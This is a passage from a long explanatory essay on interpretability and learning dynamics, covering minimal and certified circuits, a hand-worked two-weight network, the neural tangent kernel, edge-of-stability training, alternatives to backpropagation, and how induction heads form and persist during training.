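| Quasi-minimal | It contains at least one node whose removal breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | 1 |

The weakest standard is easy to meet. If you add the network's parts to an empty circuit one at a time, in any order, the circuit fails at the start and works once it has every part, so at some point adding one part must turn a failing circuit into a working one. A binary search can find such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the half where the change must occur. This takes about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. Finding a locally minimal circuit is also feasible, but the number of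 tests can grow with the square of the number of parts, so a million parts could require up to a trillion tests.

The quick search may return almost the whole network. In the table, for example, the quasi-minimal circuit has five of the six nodes. So the queries that remain tractable can find a faithful circuit and identify a part it needs, but the circuit may still be too large to understand.

Each test must also show that the circuit is faithful. On a fixed list of examples, this only requires running the network and the circuit on each one. Hadad and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every input in a continuous range, such as all pictures that differ only slightly from a given one. They joined the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input, then used verification software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They did the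 same for a range of values that might replace the activations outside the circuit. This answers part of Miller and colleagues' objection.

They tried this on image classifiers commonly used to test verification software. Circuits that other methods had found from examples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input, while the new circuits were much more robust. These guarantees, like Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers, have to allow for the worst case, and they have not yet been shown to work on large language models.

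### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Two circuits in the toy network, one made of node 1 and the other of nodes 2 and 4, have no node in common, yet both give the right output on every input. The first suggests that the network copies b, while the second suggests that it combines a with b and then cancels a. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found that this also happens in small networks trained to compute simple logical functions, where many different circuits each reproduced the network's behaviour.

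Wang and colleagues' completeness test can sometimes show that a faithful circuit is missing something. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one copy is faithful. But removing that copy from both the circuit and the model stops the circuit from working and has no effect on the model, so the circuit fails the test. The test doesn't help with the toy network, because it finds nothing missing from either circuit. Removing node 2, for example, leaves the second circuit with the same output as the whole network without node 2, and the same is true of every other removal within either circuit.

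It is better here to ask which nodes change the output when changed alone. All of the first five do. The two small circuits correctly summarise what the network computes, but neither describes everything the network does to compute it. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, they have behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious problem for anyone who assumes that a circuit with the right outputs is the mechanism. It is less of a problem for someone who also predicts what will happen when parts are changed, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, although several explanations may pass those tests too.

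### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers define a behaviour by a set of examples, and a slightly different set can give a different circuit. In a second 2025 paper, cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Méloux and colleagues reworded the prompts for a task and found that EAP-IG, a standard automatic method, produced markedly different circuits. The behaviour was the same, so at least some parts of the circuits must have depended on the wording.

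Hu and colleagues reply by pointing to research in which the heads that carried out a task changed during training and between models of different sizes, while the procedure stayed much the same. McCracken and colleagues made a similar argument about the clock and pizza algorithms. An explanation such as "find the repeated name and output the other one" might then be stable even if a list of heads is not. But researchers have to identify the procedure from the heads they find, so an unstable list makes it harder to know whether they have the right procedure.

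Anani and colleagues try to make the list itself more stable. They delete examples from the set at random, run an existing method such as EAP-IG on what is left, and repeat this many times. A part that appears in nearly all of the resulting circuits goes into the certified circuit, and a part that appears in almost none stays out. For the rest, the method makes no decision, and the circuit leaves them out too. They prove that, with high statistical confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

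r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of the circuits that must agree about a part. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, the formula gives 5.67, so the guarantee covers five changes, but each run uses only about a tenth of the examples.

The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. In GPT-2 small, they used up to 80% fewer connections on the name task and two others, with the same or higher accuracy. In image classifiers, they used up to 41% fewer neurons and were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and lost some that respond to irrelevant cues. This suggests that many parts of ordinary circuits are there only because of the particular examples used to find them.

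The guarantee covers only part of the problem, though. Rewording one prompt counts as one replacement, so rewording a hundred far exceeds a limit of five. A circuit can also be perfectly stable while depending on an irrelevant feature, if every example shares that feature. Anani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar pictures are therefore better evidence that their circuits capture the intended behaviour than the certificate is.

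## A network with two weights, worked by hand

The circuits in the last section belong to finished models, whose weights no longer change. We now turn to the second question, how a whole network changes when training corrects one of its connections. A network with two weights in a row is enough to show why this is hard to predict, and it is small enough that we can work out every training step by hand.

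An input x goes to one hidden node, which multiplies it by w₁. The output node multiplies that activation by w₂. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither node replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is therefore

f = w₂ · w₁ · x

and if the right answer is t, the loss is ½(f − t)².

### The gradient at each connection

If w₂ rises by a tiny amount, the output rises by that amount times the hidden activation, w₁x. The loss then changes by f − t times the change in the output. The same reasoning works for w₁, so the two gradients are:

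gradient for w₂ = w₁x · (f − t)

gradient for w₁ = x · w₂(f − t)

Each weight's gradient is the activation of the node that sends a signal through the connection, multiplied by the error signal of the node that receives it. The output's error signal is f − t. The hidden node's error signal is w₂(f − t), because backpropagation multiplies the output's error signal by w₂. In a larger network, backpropagation adds up the weighted error signals from all the nodes that a hidden node feeds. If the hidden node's input sum was negative and its rule replaced that sum with zero, its error signal is zero.

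Training then subtracts each gradient, multiplied by a step size η, from its weight. Suppose x and t are both 1, both weights start at 0.1, and η is 0.5. The first output is 0.01, so f − t is −0.99 and both gradients are −0.099. Both weights therefore rise by 0.0495. The table shows the first seven steps, alongside a second run in which w₂ is frozen at 0.1.

| Step | Each weight | Output | Rise in output | Output with w₂ frozen |
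|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.118 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.434 | 0.208 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.845 | 0.714 | 0.280 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 0.966 | 0.933 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

With w₂ frozen, the network would need about 540 steps to reach 0.933. It can still learn the right answer, but w₁ has to grow to almost 10 to make up for the small w₂.

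### How the two corrections interact

In the first step, changing only w₁ would add 0.00495 to the output, and so would changing only w₂. Together they add 0.01235, which is more than the sum of 0.0099. If the changes are d₁ and d₂, the new output is

(w₁ + d₁)(w₂ + d₂) = w₁w₂ + w₂d₁ + w₁d₂ + d₁d₂

The last term, 0.0495² or 0.00245, makes up the difference. About a fifth of the first improvement therefore comes from changing both weights together. The gradients do not include this part because each is calculated with the other weight held fixed.

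Smaller steps make this term negligible. With a step size of 0.01, it accounts for 0.5% of the first improvement. But the weights also interact from one step to the next, and smaller steps don't prevent that. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight, so when w₁ grows, the next correction to w₂ is larger, and vice versa. This is why the output improves most slowly at the start, when the error is largest.

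The interaction can also work against learning. If the weights start at 0.1 and −0.1, the output is −0.01 and should rise. Each correction raises the output by moving one weight closer to zero, which makes the next correction to the other weight smaller. Both weights approach zero together, and the output never rises above zero. If both weights are exactly zero, neither gets any correction, however wrong the output is.

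Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for this kind of training in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no rule that bends the sums. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, yet it learns in a very different way. For two equal weights and very small steps, the number of steps that the output needs to get from u₀ to u is

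steps = 1/(2ηs) · ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

where s is the strength of the relationship between input and output, here 1. For our run the formula gives 7.2, close to the actual 7 even though a step of 0.5 is not small. The curve it describes is S-shaped. A smaller start lengthens the flat part, but only slowly. If both weights start at 0.01, so that the first output is 100 times smaller, the network passes 0.93 after 13 steps instead of 7.

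The time also depends on s. A network with many inputs and outputs learns strong relationships sooner than weak ones, and the time each takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The loss can therefore fall in stages, with a plateau before each drop, even though the rule for changing the weights stays the same. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network trained on 32 patterns, but they expected the match to depend on the task.

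A longer chain of weights sharpens the contrast. If four weights start with the same output of 0.01, the output at first grows one-fifth as fast as it does with two weights. By the time it reaches 0.5, it grows 1.4 times as fast as it would with two weights at the same output.

The long flat start resembles grokking, but the cause is different. In the modular addition network, the training loss had already fallen and only the answers to unseen pairs were slow to improve. Here the training loss stays high because each weight is too small to pass much correction to the other. Someone who watched only the output could easily miss the growth in the weights, because over the first three steps the output rises by only 0.1 while each weight more than triples.

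### What a correction does to other inputs

To find out how far a correction for one input spreads to others, we need the gradient of the output itself, which gives the change in the output for a small change in each weight. Multiply the gradients for two inputs, x and x′, weight by weight, and add the products. The sum, K(x, x′), is the neural tangent kernel. After one small step on x, the output for x′ changes by approximately

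−η · (f(x) − t) · K(x, x′)

Network A from the first section has two inputs, with weights 2 and 1 into the hidden node, and a third weight of 2 from the hidden node to the output. The hidden node replaces negative sums with zero. On the input (1, 0), the network's output is 4. Suppose the right answer is 5 and the step size is 0.01. The output's gradient on (1, 0) is 2 for the first weight, 0 for the second and 2 for the third. On (1, 1), it is 2, 2 and 3. The kernel for this pair of inputs is the dot product of the two gradients, 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10.

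| Input | Output before | Kernel with (1, 0) | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the corrected input | 4 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.0804 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.1004 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction for (1, 0) changes the output for (1, 1) more than the output for (1, 0) itself. It also changes the output for (0, 1). The two have no active input in common, but both use the weight that leads out of the hidden node. Only the output for (−1, 0) does not change, because (−1, 0) leaves the hidden node at zero. Whether any of these side effects is good depends on the right answers for those inputs, which the calculation did not use.

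So we can predict the side effects of a single small step on any input we choose to check. Predicting the effects of many steps is harder because the kernel changes as the weights change. In the two-weight network, the kernel of the input with itself is w₁² + w₂², which grows from 0.02 to 1.87 in seven steps. If we treated it as constant, we would predict an output of 0.077 after those steps, but the true output is 0.933.

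With some other starting weights, treating the kernel as constant works very well. If w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0, w₂ only has to reach 0.1. With small enough steps, w₁ grows to 10.0005 and the kernel stays almost exactly at 100. The hidden activation hardly changes, so the network fits the answer without learning a new representation of its input. Researchers call this lazy training, in contrast to rich training, where the hidden activations change substantially.

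*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When the researchers scaled the larger network's output down, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three neurons. When they scaled the output up, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Very wide networks also train lazily under one common choice of starting weights. The theory of lazy training is nearly complete, but it doesn't cover how networks learn features, which is much of what people want to explain. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model, or training a finished model further on new examples, is close to lazy. If so, the side effects of fine-tuning should be easier to predict from the starting weights than those of the original training.

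### When a step is too large

The gradient gives the right direction only for a small change. Suppose w₁ is frozen at 2 and only w₂ learns. The output is then 2w₂, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4η. With a step size of 0.4, the factor is −0.6, so the output overshoots but the error shrinks. With a step size of 0.6, the factor is −1.4, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the error grows without limit.

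The 4 in this formula is the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. Training on a loss with constant curvature is unstable if the step size is more than 2 divided by the curvature. With more than one weight, the curvature depends on the direction the weights move in, and the largest curvature is called the sharpness. When the two-weight network gives the right answer on x = 1, its sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is equal to its kernel. A network whose output changes a lot in response to a correction therefore needs smaller steps.

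At the end of the first run, both weights are close to 1, so the sharpness is about 2 and the largest stable step is about 1, well above the 0.5 used here. Other pairs of weights also give the right answer, but some have higher sharpness. Saxe and colleagues showed that very small steps keep w₁² − w₂² constant. With such steps, weights that start at 2 and 0.1 would end at about 2.06 and 0.49, where the sharpness is 4.46 and the largest stable step is 0.45.

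With steps of 0.5, the network can't settle there. Its outputs run 0.20, 1.84, 0.08, 1.37, 0.77, 1.08, 0.96, 1.02. The loss rises in each of the first two steps, then falls. The weights end near 1.57 and 0.64, where the sharpness is only 2.9. With x = 1, each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(f − t)², so large errors bring the weights closer in size, and solutions with more equal weights are less sharp. The overshooting has moved the network to a different solution where steps of 0.5 are stable. Both solutions give the same output for every input, so you couldn't tell from the outputs which step size had produced them.

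### The edge of stability

Large networks do something similar throughout much of their training. Researchers reported in 2021 that when they computed each step from all the training data, the sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. They called this the edge of stability. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. The standard theory can't explain this, because it guarantees progress only when the sharpness is below 2/η.

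*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training does not diverge when the sharpness passes the limit. The weights begin to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. At a distance x from the middle of the swing, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also lowers the sharpness a little, in proportion to x². Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. The standard theory does not include this effect because it treats the curvature as constant.

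The individual swings are hard to predict, and often chaotic when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen and colleagues, whose work appeared at a conference in 2025, predict the average path instead. If training swings along one direction, that path follows

dw/dt = −η[ ∇L + ½σ²∇S ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at the limit, so they can calculate it without following any swing. They call the resulting path the central flow. In an image classifier trained with steps of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. From then on, the real weights stayed close to the central flow but moved steadily away from the path that ignores the swings. The formula also predicted the size of the swings.

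This is an advance on the second question because it predicts where thousands of interacting corrections will take a network. However, calculating the path still requires the gradients of both the loss and the sharpness at every point along it, so the method shows how large steps affect training but doesn't give a short description of what the network will learn. The derivation is also informal and covers only training on all the data at once, whereas language models train on a small batch of examples at each step.

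It also assumes that the sharpness rises, and researchers don't fully understand why it does. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) study this in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, using a chain with one linear neuron per layer. Our two-weight network is the simplest case of such a chain, and in our first run its sharpness rises from 0.99 to about 2. When Yoo, Song and Yun trained their chains on pictures of cats and dogs, the chains became sharper with more layers and more training examples, as larger networks do. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the step size leaves room for it to rise.

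Yoo and colleagues also found that even a very small chain can be unpredictable in detail. The point at which its sharpness suddenly dropped depended on how many digits the computer kept in its calculations. With high precision, the loss sometimes grew without limit instead of recovering.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested language models with up to 787 million weights. At various points in training, they replaced the real loss with an approximation of constant curvature and simulated training with larger and smaller steps. In one run, the approximation was as stable as the real training at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size, but its loss exploded at 1.2 times. The model was therefore training close to the limit of stability. This was common, but it disappeared when the steps became small enough, as they usually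 do late in training, and when the batches were below a certain size.

Cai and colleagues found a second way in which the approximation fails. In every pretraining run, the curvature was negative in some directions, so the loss fell faster the further the weights moved along them. The two-weight network also starts with negative curvature. When both weights are 0.1, the curvature is −0.97 in the direction in which they grow together. An approximation that kept this curvature constant could be accurate for one small step, but under it the weights would grow forever, however small the steps. In the real network, the loss levels off as the output nears 1 and rises beyond it.

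### Whether backpropagation is local

Each gradient looks local because it is the product of two numbers, one from the node at each end of the connection. For w₁, however, one of those numbers is the hidden node's error signal, w₂(f − t), which depends on the strength of a later connection. The error f − t therefore has to be multiplied by w₂ as it travels backwards. A computer can look up w₂. In a brain, a connection usually carries signals one way, so a separate pathway for errors would need the same strengths as the forward one and would have to keep matching them as they changed.

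In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and three colleagues showed that the backward strengths don't have to match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random weights. For the two-weight network, a constant b replaces w₂ in the correction to w₁, and the correction to w₂ stays the same.

Let b be −0.5, which has the wrong sign. In the first step, w₁ should rise, but it falls from 0.1 to −0.15, and the output falls from 0.010 to −0.022. The correction to w₂ depends on w₁, which is now negative, so w₂ starts to fall as well. In the third step, w₂ turns negative. The forward weight has now adapted to match the sign of the feedback weight b, though no part of the rule explicitly requires this. The corrections to w₁ therefore point in the right direction, and the output rises quickly.

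Feedback alignment reaches 0.989 after seven steps, compared with 0.933 for backpropagation, but only because b is five times as large as the initial w₂ and so produces larger corrections to w₁. In a large network, thousands of forward weights have to roughly align with the random feedback weights. Lillicrap and colleagues found that feedback alignment worked about as well as backpropagation for recognising handwritten digits, but in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found that it did much worse on more varied photographs.

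### Settling the activations first

Predictive coding changes the order of events. Instead of sending an error back and correcting the weights immediately, the network first adjusts its activations. Training fixes the output at the right answer, t, and the hidden activation h then moves until it makes this sum as small as possible:

½(h − w₁x)² + ½(t − w₂h)²

The first term measures how far h is from the value predicted from the input, and the second measures how far the output is from the value predicted from h. Their sum is smallest when h = (w₁x + w₂t)/(1 + w₂²). Each weight then changes by the step size times the sending node's settled activation times the receiving node's remaining mismatch.

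With both weights at 0.1, h settles at 0.198, almost twice its original value of 0.1. The correction to w₁ is nearly the same as in backpropagation, but the correction to w₂ is almost twice as large because it uses the settled value of h. Backpropagation would use a larger h only after w₁ had changed.

| Step | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment, b = −0.5 | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
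| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.022 | −0.022 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.050 | −0.030 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.386 | 0.431 |
| 5 | 0.434 | 0.737 | 0.640 |
| 6 | 0.714 | 0.935 | 0.789 |
| 7 | 0.933 | 0.989 | 0.881 |

Predictive coding is ahead of backpropagation at first but behind at the end, when settling absorbs about half of the error before the weights change.

Its more important advantage may be that corrections cause fewer side effects. Song and colleagues argued this in 2024 with the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear can't hear the water because its ear is injured. It should learn not to expect the sound, but it should still expect the smell, which hasn't changed.

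Suppose one hidden node receives the sight of the river and feeds two outputs, sound and smell. All three weights are 1, and the step size is 0.2. The bear expects 1 for both, but it hears 0 and smells 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden node and the weight to the sound. The expected sound falls to 0.64 and the expected smell to 0.80, because both depend on the hidden node. In predictive coding, the hidden activation first settles at 2/3. This creates a mismatch for the smell too, so training strengthens the weight to the smell while it weakens the other two. The expected sound falls to 0.85 and the expected smell to 0.97. Per unit of improvement in the sound, predictive coding does less than a third as much damage to the smell as backpropagation.

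Song and colleagues reported that this helps networks that learn from few examples or learn several tasks in sequence. But the method isn't fully local either. While the hidden activation settles, it has to respond to the output's mismatch multiplied by w₂, so the backward connection still needs the same strength as the forward one. With many layers, settling also takes many rounds of calculation for each example.

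Predictive coding has been hard to scale for a related reason. In a 2025 benchmark by Pinchetti and colleagues, it matched backpropagation in small image classifiers but fell behind in deeper ones. That year, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley used it to train networks of up to 128 layers, after changing how the strength of each layer depends on the network's width and depth. Their networks did well, but only on simple classification tasks. Neither result shows that predictive coding could train a large language model, or that it would limit side effects in one.

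## Induction heads, where one part's learning waits for another's

In the two-weight network, each weight's correction depends on the size of the other weight, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Attention heads can depend on each other in the same way. Researchers have studied this most closely in induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

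### How two heads continue a pattern

An induction head relies on a previous token head in an earlier layer. The previous token head marks each position with the token that came just before it. In the sequence A B C A, it leaves these marks:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark | none | A | B | C |

At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, A, with the marks at the earlier positions. The mark at position 2 matches, so the head copies the token there, B, to the output. This works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred in the training data, because the head compares tokens instead of looking up stored pairs.

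Neither head can make this prediction alone. Without the marks, the later head could find the first A but not the token after it. The marks help with this prediction only if a later head compares them with the current token.

This makes it hard for training to get started. For this task, the error signal reaches the previous token head through the induction head. If the induction head ignores the marks, the error signal barely pushes the previous token head to make them. If there are no marks yet, the signal barely pushes the induction head to use them.

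### A bump in the loss curve

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported a sudden change early in the training of language models and linked it to these heads. The researchers studied snapshots of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. For each snapshot, they measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text. Their score is the difference between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the loss on the 500th.

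Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, this difference was less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve also had a small bump, the only place where the loss briefly fell faster instead of gradually levelling off. Models with a single layer showed none of these changes.

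The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence by the type of model:

| Claim | Small models without neuron layers | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
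|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strongest causal evidence comes from ablations. Removing induction heads from small models without neuron layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. There were no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of each, so two changes could appear to coincide without being closely linked.

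They also changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a blend of each position's token and the one before it, which lets a single head do both jobs. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence that the circuit causes the ability than timing alone, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes is not enough to show causation. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that large models might learn many other ways of combining heads at the same moment, which could account for much of the improvement.

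Later research supports that caution. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of heads, function vector heads, learns tasks from a few worked examples in the prompt. Both results can be right, because Olsson and colleagues studied a different ability, which they measured by the general fall in loss over a long text.

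### Holding parts of the network fixed

Snapshots of a model during training can show that two heads form together, but not whether one delays the other. To find out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues intervened during training (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024). They trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no neuron layers, which took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

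Each input contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising each character's label. It first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters it had never seen.

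Singh and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts:

- **Marking.** A head in the first layer adds the previous token to each position.
- **Matching.** A head in the second layer finds the mark that matches the current token.
- **Copying.** The second head copies the label at that position to the output.

They then used a method they call clamping, which holds the activations of one or more parts at their ideal values from the start of training, so the rest of the network learns as if those parts were already finished. Only one head in the second layer was active.

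| Parts held at ideal values | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marking, matching, copying | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Marking | Matching, copying | A drop that takes under half as long |
| Copying | Marking, matching | Short plateau, then a drop that takes a quarter as long |
| Marking and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Marking and matching | Copying | Smooth |

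The result for copying was surprising because most earlier researchers had assumed copying was easy and concentrated on matching. None of the clamps left marking as the only part to be learned, so there is only indirect evidence that it would also be learned smoothly on its own.

They explain the sudden drop with a simple model that multiplies three quantities together. If each quantity is a single number, the model is the two-weight network with a third weight added. The table shows its output when the right answer is 1, the weights that learn start at 0.1, clamped weights stay at 1, and the step size is 0.5.

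| Step | All three learn | One clamped | Two clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.108 | 0.888 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| 15 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 21 | 0.868 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With two weights clamped, the output improves fastest at the start and the error halves at every step. With none clamped, the output barely seems to change for 15 steps, and then most of the improvement comes in the next six. As in the two-weight network, the feedback to each weight is weak until the other weights have grown, so gradual changes in the parts produce a sudden change in the whole. Singh and colleagues' clamping results suggest that this also happens in the transformer, whose parts are much more complicated than single weights.

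The experiment also revealed a weakness in progress measures like the ones Nanda and colleagues used to study grokking. These measures track one part while all the others are also learning. When Singh and colleagues made such a measure for copying, it showed a sudden change, even though the model learns copying smoothly when the other parts are already in place. Someone relying on this measure would have looked for the cause of the sudden change in the copying part.

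Clamping is harder to use than a progress measure because researchers have to know what the ideal activations would be. They can't simply insert the weights of a finished network. When Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer's weights to those of a network trained from a different random start, learning was much slower than with weights from the same start. Different networks store the marks in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read.

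The three parts also helped explain why some tasks take longer to learn. With more kinds of character, the sudden drop came later because matching was harder to learn, while copying took no longer. With more labels, copying took longer instead. When both parts had to learn together, either change caused a delay, so one couldn't tell from the timing which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

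### Spare heads

When all eight heads in the second layer could learn, all of them became induction heads to some degree. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest. With only Head 3 active in the second layer, the finished network was right about 98% of the time. Without Head 3, the other seven together did about as well. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned its backup heads because of dropout, but Singh and colleagues' network developed spare heads without dropout. Spare heads may instead help the network to learn quickly. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each head could learn the task on its own, but the sudden drop came later than in the full network.

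The heads also affected one another's learning. Head 3 learned fastest by itself, which may be why it formed first in the full network. But a head's speed in isolation was generally a poor guide to when it would form among the others. Head 1, for example, formed second in the full network but was among the slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads learn to correct the mistakes that Head 3 still makes. Head 1 copied some labels better than Head 3, but the other tests gave mixed results.

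### What determines the timing

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, also traces the sudden change to a chain of dependent operations, using a small attention-only network on a similar classification task. Reddy concluded that an induction head requires three nested steps, which the network learns in order, and that learning one step makes the next easier to learn. Singh and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence of dependence, because Reddy relied partly on progress measures.

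The other parts of a network may matter little to how an induction head forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe a simplified transformer. The three that grew largest during training form an induction head. When only these three could change, the head still formed, slightly sooner.

A sudden change could also have an external cause, such as a batch of especially useful training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no sign of one. The examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, and influential examples from any stage helped when the researchers inserted them into the period in which the heads formed. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that period. This is consistent with progress building up gradually before it becomes visible.

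Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing is surprisingly predictable. They trained small language models with different batch sizes and context sizes, where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each text. The number of training steps before induction heads start to form is approximately

steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the change comes after about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) with a batch of 16, and after about 780 steps (407 million tokens) with a batch of 512. The predictions correlated closely with the observed times in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. However, for the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the formula predicts only about 0.4 billion tokens, while the change came at 1 to 3 billion. Those models had a different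 vocabulary, and their step size increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the constant probably depends on details that the formula leaves out.

When more of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens, the induction heads became stronger and developed faster once they had appeared, but they did not start to form any earlier. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, they did not form at all. These facts make it possible to forecast roughly when a change will occur without knowing which heads will be involved. But Aoyama and colleagues already knew what kind of head to look for, and nobody has a similar formula for abilities researchers haven't yet discovered.

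Such changes can also happen well after the start of training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 snapshots of the language model OLMo-2 for retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text. These heads appeared abruptly after about 2 trillion tokens, halfway through the period studied. The paper covered a single training run and did not test whether the heads depended on other parts developing first.

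### Whether the heads persist

In-context learning can also fade away if training continues for long enough. Some members of Singh's team had found this earlier, and it was one reason the team began its project. Recent studies of larger models suggest that induction usually survives but the heads responsible for it can change.

In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three language models that each use about a billion weights per token. Two-thirds of the induction heads in the finished models had appeared within the first 2% of training. But many other early heads later stopped working as induction heads, so only about a third of the heads found at either point were induction heads at both.

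Xu found that some early induction heads later became detectors of repeated tokens but were still necessary for induction. A search for heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head would miss them. Other early induction heads came to draw mainly on the first token of the text, whatever it was, and removing those did not affect induction.

Induction heads seem more stable when engineers enlarge a model during training by copying its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in a finished 3-billion-weight model came from heads that were already strong early in training. The other two developed later from weak ones.

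A head's contribution can become less direct even when the head remains important. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) studied heads in OLMo-2 7B that favour copying an answer from the prompt. Their direct effect on the output peaked after 9 billion training tokens and had almost vanished by 336 billion. But removing them had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion, so later parts of the model must still have been using what these heads supplied.

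A head's effect can even reverse during training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested versions of OLMo-2 on prompts with labelled examples. Even in their earliest snapshots, the 1B and 7B models could both copy a repeated label. When each label had appeared just once, the 7B model usually avoided giving a label from its earliest snapshot onward, but the 1B model learned to do so only later. Early in training, removing the heads that detect repeated tokens made the 7B model more likely to give a label on these harder prompts, but by the end of training it made the model less likely to. Ablating these heads in an early snapshot would therefore have given the wrong prediction for the finished model.

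## Changing one weight or one fact

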